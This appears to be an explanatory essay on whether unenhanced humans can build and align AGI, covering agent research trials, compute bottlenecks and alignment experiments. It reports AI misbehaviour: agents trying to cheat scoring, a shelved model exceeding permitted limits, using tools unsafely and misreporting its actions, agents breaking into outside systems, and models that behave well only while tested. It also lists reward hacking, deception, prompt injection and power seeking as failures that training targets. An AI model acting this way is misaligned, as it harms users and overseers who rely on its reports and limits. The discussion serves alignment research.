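Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to test agents on real research without relying on a company's own measurements. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was written but not yet public, then asked the people who wrote it to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the same problem.

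They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model relies on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of AI use and graphics processors for experiments.

The team gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. But the agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to fix only one software bug. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

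The agents did much worse at deciding what was worth doing. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned these after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft in fifteen rounds. They mostly responded by adding caveats, when they should have started again with a better experiment. Both had more than half of their AI budget left at the end. On these two projects, the agents' judgement was poor, and more computing power would probably not have made them succeed.

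Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but both companies have since released stronger models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier research consists of open questions like these. Much of it may be work to improve a number that a computer can check, such as how fast a small language model trains. Agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks.

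### Waiting for people to check the work

Work that is produced quickly can still accumulate if review is slow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to the main code.

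By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Not all of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated the gain from using AI at about 1.5 times. That estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

The company's total number of pull requests had tripled by then, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by people fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent. Human reviewers left comments on about 39 percent of changes at the start and 21 percent at the end.

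Anthropic has had the same trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint there as Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company called this an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose writing code takes 60 percent of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast. The project then goes $1/(0.4+0.06) \approx 2.2$ times as fast, and even code that appeared instantly would only bring this to 2.5.

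The software company partly escaped this limit by having people check less. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that much of the human review had been unnecessary, although they could not have reversed bugs they hadn't noticed. AI laboratories may find this harder to copy, because a flawed experiment can run without errors and still give a wrong answer, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at noticing when their evidence was too weak.

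### Research labour and computing power

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to describe how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI research. Let $K$ be the computing power available for experiments and $L$ the research labour, human or artificial. With equal weights on the two, their formula for effective research effort is

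$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the shortage soon limits how much extra researchers can contribute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that salaries became a smaller share of the total cost. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes.

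But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate based on how many experiments close to the size of the leading models a company can afford. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher, and the estimate of $\sigma$ fell to $-0.10$. In their model $\sigma$ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

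To see how much depends on this, fix computing power at $K=1$ and raise labour from 1 to 10. With $\sigma = 2.58$, effort becomes

$$\left(\frac{1+10^{0.612}}{2}\right)^{1.633} \approx 4.6,$$

and with $\sigma = 0.5$ it becomes

$$\left(\frac{1+10^{-1}}{2}\right)^{-1} \approx 1.8.$$

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and it is milder than Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate. The table lists the effort for other amounts of labour.

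| Research labour | $\sigma = 2.58$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times | 35 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 1 |

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, adding labour alone can at most double the effort. The formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so ten times the computing power with the same researchers also gives only 1.8 times the effort, while ten times both gives ten times the effort. In that case, neither human thought nor computing power is the sole bottleneck.

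The data can't settle which estimate is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. If the true ratio changed much, both estimates could be badly off. When they varied their assumptions, the higher estimate ranged from 0.89 to 2.77. They describe labour and computing power as substitutes throughout, but substitutes require a value above 1, and 0.89 is slightly below that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human labour in research but leaves the limits on experiments to later work.

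On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting. This is a little more evidence of a shortage of computing power, although it doesn't show how useful the other experiments were.

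AI assistance also uses some of the computing power that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Enhanced people would have to share the same supply of chips. In the earlier example, a five-point rise in average IQ made people above 145 about 2.8 times as common, which cut twenty years of research to about twelve. If computing power stays fixed and $\sigma$ is 0.5, those extra people multiply effective effort by only 1.5. With the same diminishing returns as before, the twenty years shrink to about sixteen and a half.

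Better researchers might still get round the limit by learning more from each experiment. Someone who can predict how a large model will behave from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, which is reasonable if the new labour is only as good as the old, but leaves out much of what people hope to gain from enhancement or more capable AI.

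### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration, and their rough condition for it is

$$r \times c \times e > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the percentage improvement in algorithms that comes from 1 percent more research effort. It is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The value $c$ is the number of points that Epoch's index of AI capabilities rises when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5. The value $e$ is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if $e$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent per point.

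They put the actual figure at around 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

Even the fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's own survey of technical workers, the top of the range was a twofold gain. If that is the true gain, one point is worth only about 4 percent.

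The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the fourfold gain would exceed it. They think the loop has been getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at work that a computer can check and much more slowly at everything else.

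The best guess is that AI research still depends on a growing supply of chips and people. This doesn't count against the claim that unenhanced humans are intelligent enough to build AGI. Even if the feedback loop in AI research would die out by itself, companies can reach AGI as long as they keep adding chips and people.

### If AI systems help finish the work

Suppose a company builds AGI in 2032, and AI systems do most of the research in the final two years. Were humans intelligent enough to build it?

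The argument for yes is that people built the tools that help them. People credit Nvidia's engineers with building their processors, even though software placed the transistors. If help from software disqualified people, they would have been incapable of most of the engineering of the past few decades.

A sceptic can answer that chip software does work that people understand and could do themselves, given an impractically long time, which is different from an AI system having an idea that no person could ever have had. Newton's parents produced Newton, but nobody concludes that they could have written the *Principia*. And if people only need to start the process, the sufficiency claim is true whenever unenhanced people end up with AGI, however far the last steps were beyond their abilities.

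The two sides are talking about different thresholds. Let $a^*_{\text{alone}}$ be the ability needed to do every step without AI assistance, and $a^*_{\text{start}}$ the ability needed to build AI helpers that can do the remaining steps. $a^*_{\text{start}}$ can't be higher than $a^*_{\text{alone}}$, since anyone who could do all the work alone wouldn't need to build helpers. Human ability may lie between the two, in which case people could build general AI without enhancing themselves, but only with the help of AI.

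Which threshold matters depends on the reason for asking. Deutsch's claim that people can explain anything explicable is about $a^*_{\text{alone}}$, and an AGI whose key idea came from a machine wouldn't support it. Someone deciding whether to enhance people before trying to build AGI only needs to know about $a^*_{\text{start}}$. The sufficiency claim mainly answers that practical question, so it seems right to count AI assistance in its favour. But AI assistance doesn't guarantee success, because systems trained on human writing towards goals set by human graders may get stuck on the same problems as people.

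An experiment could show whether AI had saved people time or supplied an ability they lacked. Researchers would choose a result that AI systems found and that later progress depended on, and keep it secret. They would then give the question to several teams of very able people, with plenty of computing power but no AI assistance. This is Kirgis and colleagues' method with the roles reversed. If any team finds the result, it was within human reach and the AI only shortened $T$. If every team fails after five years, that is weaker evidence, because they might have succeeded after fifty. The evidence would be stronger if the best people in the field couldn't follow the result even after a patient explanation, because following an idea usually takes less ability than having it.

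Companies are unlikely to withhold a valuable discovery for five years, but something similar could happen by accident if a group that did not know about the AI result made the same discovery. Several people discovered backpropagation independently.

The help that companies have described so far seems mostly to save time. Much of the work Claude now leads at Anthropic is presumably work that people were leading in February, and the agents that graders failed fell short on the parts that needed judgement. Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. That is impressive, but it is still far from having ideas that no human researcher could have.

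## Whether the same ability is enough to make AI safe

Most people who want to enhance humans before anyone builds AGI expect unenhanced humans to succeed at building it but fail at aligning it, killing everyone. Let $a^*_{\text{safe}}$ be the ability needed to build an aligned AGI. It can't be lower than $a^*$, since anyone who builds an aligned AGI has built an AGI. It could be about the same, if alignment turns out to be the easy part, or much higher. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, pointed out that a team that skips alignment has less to do, so it may win a race against a more careful one. He gave nuclear fusion as a precedent, since people built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and still don't have a fusion power station. But fusion power is hard mostly because hot plasma is hard to contain, which has no obvious bearing on AI.

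### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development, and think enhancing people is the most promising thing to try afterwards. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the companion website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't think alignment is unsolvable, but they regard human researchers' belief that they have solved it as poor evidence of a solution.

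Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to alchemists, who were often sure that they were close to turning lead into gold. Knowing how to do it should feel different from only believing that you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. In most fields such mistakes do limited damage, because experiments eventually expose them. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting plans to work when they won't. In their view, then, researchers mainly lack the ability to judge their own ideas before testing them.

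Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, adds that good outcomes require precision. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but only someone who knows where and how to cut can help. He also thinks that people who only want a powerful AI can try again after each failure, because an AI that doesn't work doesn't kill anyone, while people who want a good one get only one attempt.

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

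1. People can build an AI more able than themselves, largely by trial and error.
2. Such an AI will be disastrous unless its builders align it, because only a small share of possible aims are good for people.
3. People can't recover from the first failure to align it.
4. So the builders must succeed without learning from any failure of that kind.
5. That takes more foresight and better judgement than unenhanced people have.
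6. So if unenhanced people build such an AI, the result will be disastrous.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise. Narrow targets alone wouldn't be much of a problem, since people hit them all the time. Nearly every setting of a model's trillion parameters produces gibberish, yet training finds one that writes working code by measuring errors and reducing them. Poor foresight wouldn't be fatal by itself either. Aircraft designers badly underestimated metal fatigue until two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, and then learned to design for it.

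People disagree about the third premise because it describes a machine that nobody has built. Its defenders reason that an AI with aims of its own would behave well as long as people could switch it off, so the first unmistakable failure would come only after they no longer could. A critic can answer that an AI slightly more able than people might fail clumsily, while billions of people and many other AI systems could still respond. If people could survive even half of such failures, they would often get a second attempt, and the case for enhancing humans first would be much weaker.

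On the other hand, builders might have to succeed at several first attempts. Suppose companies build ten successive systems, each powerful enough for a failure to be final, and each has a 95 percent chance of being safe. If the chances are independent, all ten are safe with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If the systems' outcomes are independent, each system would need about a 99 percent chance of being safe for there to be a 90 percent chance that the whole series is safe. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a method that works on one system is more likely to work on the next.

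The fifth premise has much the same weakness as the argument from luck, because nobody knows how to measure the foresight alignment requires or compare it with the foresight people have.

### Whether enhancement would speed up AI too

Enhanced people could work on building AI as well as on aligning it. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered this under the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central arguments, enhancement is dangerous because it is itself a path to superintelligence, but protective because it would help people prepare for superintelligence, and in particular work out how to control it.

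McAleese thought that enhancement might help people align AI more than it would help them build it. He argued that people could perhaps build superintelligent AI by trial and error, but that aligning it might require foresight, planning and mathematical ability. Citing Bostrom, he added that more intelligent people might be better at seeing why alignment matters.

His rough figures show how much the balance matters. He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. Suppose AI would arrive after $T$ years without enhancement. If enhancement makes AI research $s_c$ times as fast and alignment research $s_a$ times as fast, AI arrives after $T/s_c$ years, and the percentage risk when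 it arrives is

$$50 - T\,\frac{s_a}{s_c}.$$

With $T=20$, the risk is 30 percent if enhancement speeds up both equally, the same as without enhancement. It falls to 10 percent if alignment speeds up twice as much, and rises to 40 percent if alignment speeds up half as much. Because the risk depends only on the ratio of the two speedups, even an enormous increase in intelligence could leave it unchanged.

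There is some reason to expect a ratio above one. AI research depends heavily on computing power, which enhancement doesn't supply, while a theorist working on alignment may need little more than a whiteboard. But much alignment research now also consists of training and testing models, and the advantage would be smaller there.

tsvibt has several replies to the worry about speeding up AI. If society steers its cleverest people into dangerous research, he says, then working out how to stop it doing so is another hard problem that needs clever people. Millions of extra geniuses curing diseases would also weaken the main public reason for building AGI. And leaders of AI companies who understood the danger better might stop, since most of them don't want to die either.

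He also applies a reversal test, which asks whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and that the present level is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help. He doesn't claim that this is a real proof, and it is doubtful that lower intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk, because people a little below $a^*$ couldn't build AGI at all and would be in no danger from it. If humans can build AGI but can't align it, the present level of intelligence is close to the worst possible, and a large enough change in either direction could make people safer, though a small increase might only bring the disaster sooner.

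### How long people would have to wait

McAleese expected that if AI progress was fast, the first enhanced researchers wouldn't be ready before the first superintelligent AI. The blog post *Biological superintelligence* proposes avoiding the alignment problem by creating brain emulations or engineered human brains before AGI, but a commenter replies that altering embryos would probably take too long.

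Yudkowsky and Soares accept this objection. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, enhancement can't run alongside AI development, and even people much smarter than Einstein would probably lose a race against companies that ignored alignment. They propose stopping the companies first, then giving many enhanced researchers years or decades to work.

Selected children would need about 25 years to become researchers, so a halt that began now would have to last at least into the 2050s. It would probably have to last longer, because Yudkowsky and Soares want people more able than von Neumann, and ordinary embryo selection would almost never produce such people. They say biotechnology researchers have told them of promising near-term approaches, but they call it very uncertain whether the plan would work.

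Waiting also carries risks. By McAleese's figures, which he acknowledged are guesses, natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, or about a tenth of a point over thirty years. He put the total risk from other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, at about 8 percent this century, or 2.4 points over thirty years if it is spread evenly. Thirty more years of alignment research would remove 30 points, so on these numbers the wait is clearly worth it.

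They also imply that unenhanced people would finish the job in about fifty years. If so, a long enough halt would be sufficient without enhancement, which would only shorten it. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that unenhanced people would still be fooling themselves after fifty years. A halt might make this more likely, because researchers couldn't experiment on the more capable systems they were trying to make safe.

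### Cleverness and judgement

Even if enhancement made people much cleverer, it might not make them wiser. tsvibt answers that judgement and wisdom are also difficult mental tasks, which people would do better with more brainpower. That is plausible, but the examples of the most brilliant scientists are not very encouraging. Einstein found general relativity by thinking hard about limited evidence, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares use him as an example. He then spent most of his last thirty years on an unsuccessful unified theory of physics. Hinton's early resistance to backpropagation is a milder example of poor judgement.

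People may also avoid conclusions that would lead to them losing their jobs. tsvibt concedes that very clever people do this too, but he thinks it gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and that cleverer people see a danger as concrete sooner. For example, a person who understands how viruses spread will recoil from a used needle, even though they can't see any virus.

But seeing the danger might not be enough to make anyone stop. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both called in September for slower AI development. They presumably understand the risk fairly well, but each company has a reason to continue as long as its rivals do. A treaty or a law might help more with that problem than greater intelligence would.

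Enhanced people could also use their ability to take power, a fear Yudkowsky and Soares call "entirely reasonable". They would choose people who were already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with good incentives. They expect such people to keep ordinary human emotions, but think an AI's motives could be nothing like a person's.

### Trial and error on weaker systems

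The most direct objection to the third premise is that people could make their mistakes on AI systems too weak to do much harm. McAleese recommended turning alignment problems into concrete tests, so that researchers could improve their scores step by step, and dividing hard problems among many moderately talented people. Both would reduce the need for enhancement.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried something close to this, with AI agents as the researchers. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again. A monitor rejected methods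 that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each behaviour and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method couldn't do well by improving on only some of them. Closing 80, 50 and 20 percent of three gaps gives $(0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2)^{1/3} \approx 0.43$, and if a method fails to improve on just one test, its combined score is zero.

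| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it "knows" to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Grants a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
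| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters.

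The agents weren't supposed to make a model safer by making it less capable, but the check for this compared confidence intervals on three standard tests and could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

### Against 28 human researchers

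Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had published on at least one of the ten and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours, their best method beat the best of the 30 human ideas on all seven failures.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents made around 150 scored attempts at each failure, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. On deception, six human researchers' ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, against 85 percent for the agents' best methods. That average can mislead, because Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so at least one person had a very good idea. Researchers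 at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

The handicap makes the human results more relevant to the argument about first attempts, because the researchers had to choose a method in advance and have it work the first time, which Yudkowsky and Soares say people are bad at. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model on every test and passed the capability check. The agents succeeded largely because they could fail 150 times. So the experiment is a little evidence both that people have poor foresight about alignment and that they can manage without it when they can easily fail and try again.

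An early follow-up came closer to the worrying case of a weaker mind having to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct all ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65 percent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 percent in the released version. The difference in ability was tiny, though, at 156 against 158 on Epoch's index. The unfinished model had also already received some training related to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was improving that model's score on the same kind of simulated conversation used to measure the final result. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of their improvements would survive long further training on other tasks.

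### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI announced on September 28 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it reported its actions less reliably. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that OpenAI didn't name. In other incidents since July, agents under test exceeded their authority and broke into outside systems.

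OpenAI had also been trying to stop its models from giving up on tasks too early. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The company doesn't yet know what caused the decline. If training the model to persist contributed, then the same training made it more useful but less safe, and better capability doesn't automatically bring better alignment.

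The decision also supports trial and error, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public had the model, and the company can now try again. This was a failure to align a very capable system, and people recovered from it. Defenders of the third premise would say that this is not the kind of failure the premise is about, since GPT-6.1 Astra couldn't stop anyone from shelving it.

### Systems more able than their makers

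Neither the agents' success nor OpenAI's setback shows whether alignment methods will work on a system more capable than the people who made it, because in both cases people could tell good behaviour from bad. If a system proposes a plan that no person can understand, a human grader may approve it because it looks good. Training on such approval could teach the system to produce plans that only look good.

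A system might also behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate $p$ is probably below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would make such a clean record unlikely:

$$(1-p)^n < 0.05 \quad \text{when } p > \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below 0.3 percent, but only in situations like the tests. They set no such limit for a system that waits until the tests are over to misbehave. Builders might detect such a system by examining its network, but they can still explain only a little of what happens there.

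Researchers can practise aligning an AI more able than people by having a weak model stand in for the people and a strong model for the AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment as work on "scalable oversight", its name for aligning models smarter than humans. The experiment is sensible, but in the laboratory someone can still look up the right answers.

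Another idea is to have AI systems solve the problem. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using them to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI, but warns that they might be scheming, or only pretending to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that people could not check its solution. The tests that Chen and colleagues used do check for ten known failures, but not for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

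People have sometimes got a dangerous machine right the first time after practising on weaker ones. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor without an accident. They had first built smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and used them to measure how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. They knew from theory that the reaction would keep going once this number reached one, so they could predict roughly how many layers the full pile would need.

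Nobody has found a number like that for alignment. Builders can forecast a model's average error from smaller models, but its behaviour towards people may be much harder to forecast. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on larger models, but the largest had 14 billion parameters and was far less able than the people testing it.
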